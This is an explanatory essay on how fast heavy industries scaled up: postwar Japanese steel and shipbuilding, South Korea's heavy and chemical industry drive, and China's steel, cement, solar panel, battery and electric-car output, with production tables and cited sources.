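In 1949 Joseph Dodge, an American adviser to the occupation authorities, had the government balance its budget, stop new lending by the state bank and abolish most controls on prices and distribution. Japanese companies now had to compete with foreign ones. From June 1950, American forces fighting in Korea bought steel, vehicles and repairs from Japan. The orders kept factories busy and brought in dollars that Japan could spend on foreign equipment.

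### New steelworks on the coast

Japan's old steelworks remained outdated despite the recovery. In 1949 more than half of the country's rolling capacity dated from before the war with China began in 1937. Japan was especially short of strip mills, which roll steel into long continuous sheets and need far less labour than older methods.

Steelmakers modernised through a series of government-supported investment plans known as rationalisation programmes. The first, from 1951 to 1955, concentrated on rolling mills. The second and third, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, added large new works that handled every stage from ore to finished steel. A state development bank offered cheap loans, and the government cut taxes for companies that installed approved equipment.

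The most powerful tool was control of foreign currency. Exporters had to hand their dollars to the government, which decided who could spend them. In the 1950s, officials allocated 70–80% of the import budget to particular goods, and often to particular companies. They could give a steelmaker currency for a strip mill while limiting imports of competing products. They also rewarded companies that exported or invested.

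Steelmakers built new works beside deep water, often on reclaimed land. Kawasaki Steel lit its first blast furnace at Chiba, on Tokyo Bay, in 1953. Japan had little good ore or coking coal, but ships could deliver both directly to the works and take finished steel away. As ships became larger, the cost of carrying a tonne of ore fell, and inland steelmakers lost much of their advantage from being near a mine.

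Japanese steelmakers also adopted the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian invention that removes carbon from molten iron by blowing pure oxygen into it. A batch takes less than an hour, compared with many hours in the older open-hearth furnace, so one furnace can make much more steel in a day. Yawata, then Japan's largest steelmaker, installed its first in 1957. By 1970 oxygen furnaces made about four-fifths of Japan's steel and about half of America's. American companies had invested heavily in open-hearth furnaces that still worked, while Japan was adding so much capacity that most of its equipment was new.

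Japan's steel output rose from 6.5 million tonnes in 1951 to 41 million in 1965, making the country the third-largest producer after the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan*. Individual plants also became very large. In December 1972, a single blast furnace at Fukuyama made 313,500 tonnes of pig iron. At that rate, it would have matched the weight of Japan's entire 1946 steel output in less than two months.

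### How Japanese yards built bigger ships

American wartime shipyards welded large sections of a ship in workshops and then lifted them into place. This method, now usually called block construction, came to Japan partly through an American company, National Bulk Carriers. The company leased part of the former navy yard at Kure in 1951, brought in managers who knew wartime methods, and let engineers from other Japanese companies study the work.

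Block construction suited oil tankers particularly well. A tanker is mostly a series of similar tanks, so a yard can repeat the same sections many times. Japanese yards also had experienced naval engineers and, increasingly, cheap domestic steel. As oil consumption grew, shipowners ordered larger tankers, and companies built new docks to fit them.

Shipyards bought plate from steelmakers and built bulk carriers that made the steelmakers' imported ore cheaper. But most of the demand for ships came from abroad. Export vessels eventually made up 82% of the tonnage Japanese yards built, according to *Chapter 4 Shipbuilding*, a report by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT).

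### South Korea's Heavy and Chemical Industry drive

In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee announced a plan to build up steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. His main reason was military. The United States had said in 1969 that its Asian allies should take more responsibility for their own defence, North Korea already had a large arms industry, and early South Korean attempts to make weapons had failed partly because of poor materials. The plan drew heavily on a Japanese one from 1958.

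South Korea's government financed its heavy-industry drive partly through policy loans, which banks issued to serve government objectives and which made up about half of all domestic credit (Lane 2025, *Manufacturing Revolutions*). Their interest rates averaged five percentage points lower than those on ordinary loans, and borrowers had longer to repay. Favoured producers also received tax breaks and paid little or no duty on imported inputs.

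South Korea's planners wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of exports by 1980, and the country reached that share by 1983. The government expected companies to earn foreign currency in return for its support, which limited how long a subsidised company could survive by selling poor products to captive customers at home. After Park's assassination in 1979, his successors began dismantling the heavy and chemical industry drive.

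### POSCO and the Ulsan shipyard

Two of South Korea's best-known heavy-industry projects started before the drive. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked finance for an integrated steelworks. The World Bank concluded that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel", meaning that its resources would be better used in other industries.

The South Korean government turned to Japan, which had agreed to pay compensation after its colonial rule. Some of that money went into a new steelworks for Pohang Iron and Steel, now POSCO, and Japanese steelmakers supplied technical help. The first phase took 39 months to build, from April 1970 to July 1973, and could make about 1.03 million tonnes a year. Expansions raised capacity to 2.6 million tonnes in 1976, 5.5 million in 1978 and 8.5 million in February 1981, so capacity doubled every two and a half years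 on average.

The low base explains part of that speed. POSCO's first phase was less than 1% the size of Japan's steel industry, and its last two expansions each added about three million tonnes. South Korea's total steel output grew more slowly in the 1980s, with a doubling time of just over seven years. It rose from 8.6 million tonnes in 1980 to 16.8 million in 1987, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Crude steel production by country, 1980–2013*.

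Hyundai was a construction company that had never built a large ship when it broke ground on its shipyard at Ulsan in March 1972. It bought a tanker design from a Scottish shipbuilder, borrowed from European banks and won an order from a Greek shipowner for two tankers that could each carry about 260,000 tons. Workers built the dock and the first ships at the same time. Hyundai held the naming ceremony for the tankers in June 1974, 27 months after work started. Calship started from bare ground in 1941 and delivered its first Liberty ship in about 13 months, but a Liberty ship could carry only about a twenty-fifth as much cargo as one of Hyundai's tankers.

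By then the market for tankers was collapsing. South Korea won only 3.7% of the world's new ship orders in 1975 and 2.5% in 1976, according to Maritime Reporter's *World Shipbuilding* (1986). Hyundai started its own shipping line with tankers that buyers had refused. The company survived the slump, and by the mid-1980s its Ulsan shipyard was the largest in the world. In 2025 South Korean yards completed 27.6% of the world's ship tonnage, twice Japan's share but about half of China's, according to the Japan Ship Exporters' Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*.

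### Did the drive cause the growth?

Targeted industries might have grown quickly without help, so Lane compares them with other Korean manufacturing industries before and after 1973. The two groups grew at similar rates from 1967 to 1972. If that would have continued without the drive, the gap that opened afterwards measures the drive's effect.

In Lane's preferred estimate, the drive raised targeted industries' output by an average of 128% relative to other industries from 1973 to 1986. Employment rose by 64%, investment by 81% and value added per worker by 17%, while prices were almost 10% lower. Most of the extra output therefore came from more workers, machines and materials. With broader industry categories, Lane's method gives a smaller output gain of about 77%.

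Companies that used steel, chemicals and other targeted products also did well. If an industry's purchases from targeted industries were one percentage point higher as a share of its output, its value added rose by 4.4% and its prices were about 0.5% lower. The price result is less convincing, since these industries' prices were already falling relative to others before 1973. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little. Investment elsewhere in manufacturing kept growing, so Lane finds no sign that the drive displaced it.

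Lane leaves out the cost of the policy, so these results do not show that South Korea spent its money well. *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2021) also finds that output and output per worker grew faster in the targeted industries and regions, but that total factor productivity did not. Within those industries, more capital and labour went to plants that used them poorly, especially new ones.

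This can happen even if every plant improves. If cheap loans let the less efficient plants grow fastest, their growing share of the industry holds down its average productivity. Average productivity could likewise fall in wartime America as the mix of products changed, even while each product became easier to make.

Lane estimates that total factor productivity was 0–6% higher in targeted plants than in other plants between 1980 and 1986, and that productivity in the targeted industries tended to rise modestly. Even a 6% difference is much smaller than the 128% gain in output.

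Whether the benefits exceeded the costs depends mainly on how long the learning lasted. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, estimate that without the drive, South Korea's welfare, a measure of living standards over time, would have been 3–4% lower. The economics blogger himaginary (2021), in *韓国の重化学工業化産業政策の効果*, reported that an earlier version of the paper put the loss at 22–31%. Both versions found a net benefit, but such a large revision makes it hard to put much weight on any exact figure. The evidence that companies grew is stronger, because both versions found that subsidised companies were still larger than unsubsidised ones thirty years after the subsidies ended.

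### What limited the pace

Foreign exchange was the tightest limit early on. Neither country could make all the rolling mills, furnaces and control equipment it needed, so each had to import the rest and pay in dollars, which it could not print. Japan rationed its export earnings, while South Korea relied more on foreign loans and payments from Japan. More domestic saving would not have solved the problem unless foreign sellers had been willing to accept those savings for machinery.

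Engineers were scarcer in South Korea than in Japan, which had run large steelworks and naval yards for decades. Japan's former naval engineers could start designing merchant ships almost at once. In South Korea, POSCO sent hundreds of employees to train in Japanese mills before its own mill opened, and Hyundai sent staff to train in Scotland.

Cheap energy helped Japan until 1973. The price of imported crude oil fell by about a quarter between 1956 and 1961, according to figures in *A Social History of Science and Technology in Contemporary Japan*. After the oil crisis, energy-intensive industries had too much capacity, and the government soon helped some of them scrap plants. Japanese steel output fell from 119 million tonnes in 1973 to 111 million in 1980. But POSCO also paid the higher energy prices, and it expanded eightfold over roughly the same years. Weak demand therefore better explains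 why Japanese steel output stopped growing. Japan was already making more than a tonne of steel per person by 1973, and a forecast that year of continued growth in domestic demand proved too optimistic.

A fall in demand also ended the rapid growth of shipbuilding. In fiscal 1973 Japanese yards had a record backlog of 62 million gross tons, about four years' work, according to MLIT's *II-(IV) VESSELS* (1974). New orders fell by 72% the next year, and orders for export tankers by 88%. The demand that Japan had built its docks to meet did not return for decades. Because yards still had a backlog to work through, world completions stayed near 34 million gross tons through 1976, then fell to 13.1 million by 1980, according to Digital Wave Publishing's *World Shipbuilding*.

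### What being behind contributed

Japan could skip much of the work that a country at the technological frontier has to do to invent better equipment, test it and find out whether anyone will buy the product. Its steelmakers bought types of strip mill already in use elsewhere and learned from American and European experience. South Korea could also copy Japan, including its choice of industries. Latecomers had fewer old plants to protect, which made it easier to start with the newest equipment at its most efficient size.

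Adopting foreign technology adds less to growth as a country catches up. By the 1980s Japan had almost matched the United States in total factor productivity, according to RIETI's overview, and Japanese companies increasingly had to develop new technology themselves. Growth had already slowed after 1973, when much of the gap had closed, but oil was also expensive and demand weak, so the effect of catching up is hard to isolate.

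Most poor countries were also far behind the frontier, and few grew like Japan or South Korea. Lane compares South Korea with countries at a similar level of development and finds that after 1972 it was 11–13% more likely to gain an export advantage in a given heavy or chemical product. Foreign technology was available to many countries, but they also needed the money to buy it, people who could run it and somewhere to sell the output.

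## How did China come to make half of the world's steel and cement?

China's steel output nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, doubling about every three and a half years. Japan's output had taken about five years to double during its postwar boom. China grew faster even though it already made more steel in 2000 than Japan did when that boom ended. China made 52% of the world's steel in 2025, according to *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), the yearbook of the industry association worldsteel. *Cement* (Hatfield, 2026) puts China's share of world cement output at about 45%, down from more than half a few years earlier. China had tried to speed up the growth of heavy industry once before, in 1958, and that attempt ended in famine.

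### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to turn a farming country into an industrial one within a few years. Its best-known promise was to overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years. In August 1958 party leaders set that year's target at 10.7 million tonnes, twice the output of 1957, with only four months left. The existing steelworks could not make that much, so the party told villagers to smelt iron themselves. They built small furnaces in fields and backyards, fed them with local ore, cooking pots and farm tools, and cut down trees for fuel. As many as 90 million people took part.

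The government announced steel output of 11 million tonnes for the year but later cut the figure to 8 million, because the other 3 million were useless. The small furnaces produced mostly brittle pig iron full of impurities. This was an extreme case of the problem with measuring output in tonnes, since unusable metal still counted toward the target.

The drive also ran through the autumn harvest, and crops rotted in the fields while farmers tended furnaces. Local officials still reported record harvests, and the state took grain from the villages based on these false reports. Grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 144 million in 1960, according to official figures. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 55 million.

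Larger steelworks kept total output rising until 1960, when it reached 18.7 million tonnes, having doubled every 20 months since 1957. By 1962 it had fallen to 6.7 million tonnes, so the doubling time for 1957 to 1962 was about 16 years. The fall was partly deliberate, because the government closed plants and sent about 20 million townspeople back to the countryside to grow food. Steel output did not return to its 1960 level until 1971.

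Investment was already high during the campaign. China invested about 44% of its national income in 1959, much the same share as in the 2000s, although the 1959 figure uses an older official measure that left out most services, which makes the share look higher. A high investment rate therefore can't explain the later growth in output on its own.

### Output since 1990

The figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Those for 1990 to 2007 are from its *Output of Industrial Products by Region*, and those for 2025 are from its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

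| Year | Steel (million tonnes) | Cement (million tonnes) | Electricity (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 66 | 210 | 621 |
| 1995 | 95 | 476 | 1,007 |
| 2000 | 129 | 597 | 1,356 |
| 2001 | 152 | 661 | 1,481 |
| 2002 | 182 | 725 | 1,654 |
| 2003 | 222 | 862 | 1,911 |
| 2004 | 283 | 967 | 2,203 |
| 2005 | 353 | 1,069 | 2,500 |
| 2006 | 419 | 1,237 | 2,866 |
| 2007 | 489 | 1,361 | 3,282 |
| 2025 | 961 | 1,690 | 10,575 |

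| Output | Growth factor, 2000 to 2007 | Doubling time, 2000 to 2007 | Average yearly addition, 2000 to 2007 | Doubling time, 1990 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 3.8 | 3.6 years | 52 million tonnes | 9.1 years |
| Cement | 2.3 | 5.9 years | 109 million tonnes | 11.6 years |
| Electricity | 2.4 | 5.5 years | 275 billion kWh | 8.6 years |

Cement had its fastest stretch earlier, between 1990 and 1995, when output doubled about every four years.

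These growth factors are high but not unheard of. POSCO's capacity doubled every two and a half years in the 1970s, and American munitions output doubled in months. China's growth is exceptional for how much it added each year. The Soviet Union added 14 million tonnes of annual steel output between 1928 and 1940, and Japan added 111 million between 1953 and 1973. China added 136 million in two years, from 2004 to 2006. In 2007 Hebei province alone made 106 million tonnes, more than the United States.

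The growth rate and the amount added each year can also move in opposite directions. Chinese steel output grew 27% in 2004, adding 61 million tonnes, and 17% in 2007, adding 70 million. According to Economic Policy Institute figures, output still rose by an average of 48 million tonnes a year between 2007 and 2013, although the doubling time had lengthened to nine years. Electricity follows the same pattern over a longer period. A rise of 4.8% in 2025 added about 480 billion kWh, more than the country's entire output in 1985.

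By 2000 China's steel industry was already the largest in the world, but its output was low for the size of the country's population. China made about 100 kg of steel per person that year, compared with more than a tonne in Japan in 1973, so demand had room to grow for a long time.

### Who used the steel and cement

Most of the steel and cement went into cities. The share of China's people living in towns and cities rose from about 36% in 2000 to 68% by the end of 2025. In the 2000s the urban population grew by roughly 20 million a year, and the new residents needed housing, roads, sewers and power lines. Construction still used 58% of China's steel in 2020, according to a Chinese research institute's figures cited in SteelOrbis' *China's real estate investments fall further in Jan-Oct 2026* (2026).

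Exports were the other source of demand. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and other countries bought more and more of its machinery, ships and appliances, which contain a lot of steel. When foreign demand collapsed in the financial crisis, the government replaced it with a huge building programme. American steel output fell by more than a third in 2009, while China's rose 13%.

### Who paid for the plants

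Investment rose from about a third of China's GDP in 2000 to more than 40% by mid-decade, and peaked at about 47% around 2011. Rich countries typically invest between a fifth and a quarter of theirs. Chinese households saved heavily and earned little interest on their deposits, so state banks could lend cheaply to companies and local governments.

Local officials had strong reasons to want a steelworks. Their promotion depended partly on economic growth, and a plant brought tax revenue and jobs. They could offer companies cheap land, help them get loans and overlook pollution. In 2003 a private company called Tieben began building a steelworks in Jiangsu province with a planned capacity of 8.4 million tonnes a year, about the same as POSCO's in 1981. A project that large needed approval from Beijing, so local officials split it on paper into 22 smaller ones that they could approve themselves.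 The central government stopped the work in 2004.

Output by province fits this account of local competition. In 2007, 22 of the 31 provinces and equivalent regions each made more than 5 million tonnes of steel. Every region made cement, but that is weaker evidence because cement is too heavy and cheap to be worth shipping far.

Migrants from the countryside did much of the building. By 2008 there were about 225 million migrant workers, which in Chinese statistics means rural people with non-farm jobs, whether or not they have left home. These workers could be spared from farming, unlike in 1958, because farming had become far more productive. The grain harvest of 2025 was about five times that of 1960.

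### How long a plant took to build

China's first modern coastal steelworks, Baosteel near Shanghai, took almost seven years from groundbreaking in December 1978 to its first iron in September 1985. Japanese companies supplied most of the equipment, and the government, short of money, slowed the project partway through. Builders started on a much larger works at Caofeidian, east of Beijing, in March 2007 and lit its first blast furnace 26 months later. Baosteel's new works at Zhanjiang, in the south, took 28 months, from May 2013 to September 2015.

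Chinese-made equipment helped China expand its steel and cement production. Engineering institutes that had learned from imported plants began to produce standard-design blast furnaces, converters and rolling mills at well below foreign prices. The cement industry followed the same course. In 2000 it relied mainly on small vertical kilns, but within about ten years most of its output came from large rotary kilns that use waste heat to prepare the raw material. Chinese companies made these kilns and usually finished a production line in one to two years.

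None of this is dramatically faster than earlier cases. POSCO's first phase took 39 months, and large American war plants took one to two years to start operating. China's steel ramp was fast mainly because companies built so many plants at once. If a plant takes two years and the country adds 70 million tonnes of output a year, plants with a capacity of about 140 million tonnes must be under construction at any moment, which is more than China's total output in 2000. (The true figure would be lower to the extent that companies got more out of existing furnaces.)

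India led Asia's steelmaking expansion between 2021 and 2025, adding 41 million tonnes of capacity, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*. At its 2005 pace, China added that much steel output in seven months.

### Why the growth ended

Demand for cement depends on how quickly a country adds to its buildings and roads, not on how many it has. Suppose a city has 100 apartment blocks, and each year it builds ten more and replaces one old one. It needs concrete for eleven blocks a year. If the city stops growing, it needs concrete only for the one replacement. Cement output can therefore fall steeply even when a country's growth only slows.

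China's urban population grew by about 10 million in 2025, half the pace of the 2000s, and its total population shrank. The country produced 2.38 billion tonnes of cement in 2020, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2020*, and 29% less in 2025. Steel output peaked in 2020 at 1.065 billion tonnes, according to worldsteel data reproduced by Wikipedia, and was 10% lower in 2025. Output of electricity, which has many uses besides construction, kept growing.

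China's steel use per person fell from 669 kg in 2021 to 562 kg in 2025. That is still more than twice the American figure, so worldsteel's data give no reason to think the decline is over. However, South Korea uses 844 kg per person, much of it in ships and cars for export, and demand does not level off at the same point in every country.

The slowdown became a slump because of the property market. Developers had borrowed heavily and sold apartments before building them, and many ran out of money after the government limited their borrowing in 2020. In the first ten months of 2026, property investment was 21.6% lower than a year earlier, and the floor area of new building projects was down 24.4%. SteelOrbis estimates that builders are now starting less than a quarter of the floor space they started in 2021.

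Steelmakers sold part of the surplus abroad. Reuters' *China Steel Output Hit 7-Year Low on Property Market Slump* (2026) reports that exports reached a record in 2025, but output still fell 4.4%. Output fell another 2.8% in the first ten months of 2026, to 796 million tonnes, according to SteelOrbis' *China's crude steel output down 2.8 percent in January-October 2026* (2026). If it keeps falling at that rate, the total for the year will be about 935 million tonnes. Exports also fell after China began requiring licences for them in January, according to SteelOrbis' *China's steel exports down 2.3% in Jan-Oct* (2026).

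Cement output rose 6.8% in January and February, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation from January to February 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence of a recovery because those months include the New Year holiday and normally account for only about a tenth of the year's output.

China had too many plants well before demand fell. In 2016 it could make 1.165 billion tonnes of steel a year, according to *Iron and Steel* (Fenton and Tuck, 2019). It made 808 million tonnes that year, or 69% of capacity. Local governments were reluctant to let plants close, for the same reasons they had wanted them built. By late 2025 China had more than half of the world's excess steel capacity, according to *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* (Groeneweg, 2026).

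Cement plants are in a similar position. They burn limestone and clay into clinker, then grind it with other materials, so a tonne of clinker should make more than a tonne of cement. In Hatfield's figures, India made 1.18 tonnes of cement in 2025 for each tonne of clinker capacity, while China made only 0.94.

Investment also began to produce less growth. In the mid-2000s China invested about 40% of GDP and its economy grew by more than 10% a year, so each extra yuan of annual output took about four yuan of investment. In 2025 the economy grew 5.0% at a similar investment rate, so each extra yuan took about eight. This ratio is crude because it doesn't account for other causes of the slowdown, but those causes alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

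Pollution limits came late and had less effect. After severe smog in northern China in early 2013, Hebei promised to eliminate 60 million tonnes of steel capacity, and from 2017 the government made mills in the region cut output in winter. National steel output kept rising for several years. Since 2021 the government has also pressed steelmakers to keep annual output from rising, partly to reduce carbon emissions, so weak demand may not explain the whole decline.

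### Can the figures be trusted?

China's statistics for rolled steel (sheets, bars and beams) overstate output. In 2025 China reported 1,446 million tonnes of rolled steel from only 961 million tonnes of crude steel, because one mill often rolls another's products again and both report the tonnage. For 2007, the China Steel Association estimated that removing this double counting would cut the total from 566 million tonnes to 458 million. Crude steel is a safer measure because each tonne solidifies from liquid steel only once.

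Crude steel has the opposite problem, because mills have sometimes hidden output. In 2017 the government shut down hundreds of illegal furnaces that melted scrap into poor-quality steel and whose output mostly went unreported. Legal mills then took over their customers. Reported output rose from 808 million tonnes in 2016 (AIST, *Global Steel Production Grew in 2016. Here's How Much*, 2017) to 920 million in 2018, but some of that growth only replaced steel that had previously gone uncounted.

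The recent limits on output give mills another reason to under-report. In worldsteel's figures, crude steel output fell 4.4% in 2025, but output of pig iron, its main ingredient, fell only 1.8%. Under-reporting could explain the gap, but mills may also have used less scrap.

Iron ore trade provides an independent check on China's reported pig iron output, because exporting countries keep their own records. Japanese and South Korean furnaces use about 1.6 tonnes of ore per tonne of pig iron. At that ratio, the 1,238 million tonnes of ore China imported in 2024 would be enough for about nine-tenths of the pig iron it reported, and its own mines could easily have supplied the rest. The import figure is plausible, since Australia and Brazil, the two largest exporters, together shipped 1,291 million tonnes that year.

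Cement output is harder to check because the limestone is local and little cement is traded internationally. The trade magazine Global Cement (2026) leaves China out of its count of the world's plants on the grounds that Chinese data "can be unreliable".

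## How fast did China scale solar panels, batteries and electric cars?

China's output of solar panels grew nearly sixtyfold between 2010 and 2024, doubling about every two and a half years. Output of lithium-ion batteries and electric cars grew faster in bursts, with each doubling in less than a year between 2020 and 2022. That was not far behind the growth of American munitions output in World War II. All of these industries started small, which explains some of the speed. Solar output then fell in 2025, and module output in the first half of 2026 was a third lower than a year earlier, because factories could make far more panels than buyers wanted.

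### Output since 2010

Manufacturers measure solar modules, or finished panels, by the power they produce in full sun, and batteries by the energy they can store. One gigawatt (GW) of modules is about two million large panels, and one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of batteries is enough for roughly 17,000 electric cars.

| Year | Solar modules (GW) | Lithium-ion cells (GWh) | Electric vehicles (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
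| 2010 | 11 | – | 0.008 (2011) |
| 2016 | 54 | – | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 125 | 157 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 289 | 750 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 627 | 1,170 | 12.9 |
| 2025 | 575 | about 1,760 (vehicles and storage only) | 16.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 201 | – | – |

| Doubling time (years) | 2010–16 | 2016–20 | 2020–22 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Lithium-ion cells | – | – | 0.9 | 3.1 |
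| Electric vehicles | 0.8 (from 2011) | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Most of the module figures originally come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA), a trade body. The International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS) published the 2016 and 2022 figures in *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2016* (2020) and *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2022* (2023), and the 2024 figure in *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025). The later figures are from TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* and *CPIA*. The vehicle counts come from China's car industry association and include plug-in hybrids, buses and trucks. The battery series starts late because official statistics long counted batteries by number, which gives a phone battery the same weight as a car cell.

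China made about half of the world's solar panels in 2010, 69% in 2016 and 86% in 2024, then fell to 83% in 2025. It also makes at least three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells and about 70% of its electric cars.

The first surge in electric vehicle output was fast mostly because it started from a low base, and output dipped in 2019 after the government cut purchase subsidies. The second surge is more impressive because it started from more than a million vehicles a year. But electric cars largely replaced petrol cars. China's total vehicle output rose only 7% between 2020 and 2022, from 25.2 million to 27.0 million, while electric output rose fivefold. Carmakers could keep their suppliers of seats, glass and tyres, and sometimes their factories, and most of the new capacity was in batteries.

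Even for solar, sources can differ on whether output rose or fell. China's statistics bureau counted 832.7 GW of solar cells in 2025, up 7.6%, TaiyangNews reported. SolarPower Europe, another trade body, put the figure at about 660 GW, down 5%, according to GreentechLead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025*. The bureau's number is higher than CPIA's 757 GW total for the whole world, so the bureau probably counted some cells twice, much as steel is double-counted in the rolled-steel statistics.

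### Capacity ran ahead of output

Nameplate capacity is what a factory could make in a year if it ran as designed without interruption. In 2016 Chinese solar module factories made 54 GW of modules, 68% of their nameplate capacity of 79 GW. In 2024 they made 627 GW, 54% of their capacity of 1,156 GW. If capacity has not changed since the end of 2025, they ran at about 37% of capacity in the first half of 2026.

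Some of the unused capacity is obsolete. A cell design called PERC fell from 64% of the world market in 2023 to about 20% in 2024, while TOPCon, a more efficient design, rose from 30% to 70%. Manufacturers can upgrade some PERC lines, but others sit idle and may still appear in the statistics. This could be one reason estimates vary so much. For 2024, IEA PVPS puts the world's module capacity at 1,405 GW, while Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026* gives 1,039 GW.

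Forecasts based on capacity can therefore be badly wrong about output. In Enerdata's figures, world module capacity doubled every 20 months between 2021 and 2025, while world output of solar cells took about 31 months to double. Capacity is still useful evidence of how quickly companies can build and equip factories.

### From polysilicon to panels

Solar manufacturing starts with polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Manufacturers melt it, grow it into ingots, and slice the ingots into wafers about an eighth of a millimetre thick. They turn the wafers into cells, then connect the cells and seal them behind glass to make a module.

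The next table uses CPIA's first published 2024 figures, from pv magazine's *China deploys 277.57 GW of solar in 2024* (2025), to keep the steps comparable. Its module figure is lower than the 627 GW above, which matches a later revision. World shares are from IEA PVPS.

| Chinese output | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 | Doubling time, 2016–22 | Doubling time, 2022–24 | World share, 2016 | World share, 2024 |
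|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon (thousand tonnes) | 194 | 827 | 1,820 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 49% | 93% |
| Wafers (GW) | 65 | 357 | 753 | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 87% | 97% |
| Cells (GW) | 51 | 318 | 654 | 2.3 years | 1.9 years | 68% | 90% |
| Modules (GW) | 54 | 289 | 588 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 69% | 86% |

Between 2016 and 2024, China's production capacity rose 21-fold for solar cells, 16-fold for wafers and 15-fold for modules. Polysilicon lagged at first. In 2016 China already made most of the world's wafers, but it had to import 136,000 of the 330,000 tonnes of polysilicon it used.

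A module factory mostly assembles parts, and a company can equip one in well under a year. A polysilicon plant is a chemical plant that turns silicon into a gas, purifies the gas and deposits the silicon again as a solid. Chinese companies have typically needed 12 to 18 months to build one, plus some months to reach full output, so polysilicon is likely to run short first when every step of solar panel production expands at once.

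That happened in 2021. Years of low prices had led two large South Korean producers to stop making solar-grade polysilicon at home in 2020, shortly before demand surged. The price was about $7 a kilogram in mid-2020. It peaked at $39 in 2022, according to PV Tech's *Chinese firms account for nine of the top ten polysilicon manufacturers*. Solar panel prices rose about 20% in a year, according to Green Building Africa's *Diversifying Solar PV Supply Chains Will Reduce Risk of Manufacturer Bankruptsy*.

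The shortage slowed growth, but world wafer output still rose 39% in 2021 and 64% in 2022, then 79% in 2023 as new polysilicon plants opened. Manufacturers also reduced the polysilicon needed per watt of solar cell from 5.6 grams in 2015 to about 2 grams in 2024 by making thinner wafers, wasting less in slicing and designing more efficient cells. Growth in polysilicon tonnage therefore understates growth in the industry's ability to make panels.

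High prices had encouraged many companies to build, and their plants opened at about the same time. Chinese polysilicon capacity reached 2.85 million tonnes in 2024, up from 15,000 in 2008, according to CEIC's *China Photovoltaic*. At 2 grams per watt, that was enough for about 1,400 GW of panels, almost twice what the world made that year. The price fell below $4.50, less than most producers spent just to run their plants. By June 2025 Chinese producers held 367,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, nearly four months' output at the time, according to TaiyangNews' *China Dominates 2024 Global Polysilicon Production*. The consultancy Bernreuter Research expects another serious shortage by 2028 if the surplus plants close.

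Lithium went through the same cycle. As electric-car sales took off, the Chinese price of lithium carbonate rose from about 50,000 yuan a tonne at the start of 2021 to nearly 600,000 in late 2022. New mines and refineries then opened, demand grew more slowly than their owners had expected, and by mid-2025 the price was back to about 60,000 yuan. Battery makers also built too many cell factories, and world capacity in 2024 was about 3,000 GWh, roughly three times demand.

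Unlike solar module output, battery output kept rising in 2025, partly because of demand for batteries that store power for the grid. By the end of that year, China had 136 GW of storage from these batteries and similar new technologies, more than 40 times as much as five years earlier, according to IEA PVPS. This figure measures total capacity rather than annual output, but doubling that capacity every 11 months required many new cells.

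### Subsidies, suppliers and scale

The International Energy Agency's *The world needs more diverse solar panel supply chains* credits Chinese industrial policy with expanding both the production of panels and the market for them. The domestic market mattered especially after European demand weakened and the United States imposed duties. From 2013 China paid large solar farms a guaranteed price of 0.90 to 1.00 yuan per kilowatt-hour, depending on how sunny the region was, according to IEA PVPS's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2014* (2020). A surcharge on electricity bills funded the scheme. The government lowered the price as panels became cheaper. In 2022 it ended national subsidies for new home systems, the last to receive them.

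Local governments also bought shares in companies. In 2001 companies linked to the city of Wuxi provided about $6 million to start Suntech, which became the world's largest panel maker within ten years. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. In 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into the electric-car maker NIO when it was nearly out of money.

As in South Korea, growth after a subsidy doesn't show that the subsidy caused it. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese cities that introduced solar subsidies with similar cities that did not. Subsidies for production and innovation raised output and patenting, while subsidies for installing panels had much weaker effects on local manufacturers. This is good evidence that local support changed where companies grew, but weaker evidence that it raised national output, because some of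 that growth might otherwise have happened in another city.

Subsidies also explain the start of the scale-up better than its latest stage. IEA PVPS attributes the recent solar overcapacity mainly to private investment. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that government support per electric car fell by about two-thirds between 2018 and 2023, while output rose more than sevenfold.

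By then, companies could buy nearly everything they needed in China. Early Chinese solar factories imported much of their equipment, but by 2022 the world's ten largest suppliers of it were all Chinese, according to pv magazine USA's *Diversifying the solar supply chain necessary to meet climate goals* (2022). These suppliers sold similar production lines to many customers, so newcomers did not have to develop their own processes. The switch from PERC to TOPCon shows how quickly such equipment could spread.

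Standard products helped China scale up solar production. Most solar manufacturers use a few common wafer sizes, so one company's wafers fit another's cell line. Suppliers of glass, frames and chemicals set up near their customers, especially around Shanghai, which reduced transport costs and delays. Battery and car companies also benefited from having suppliers nearby.

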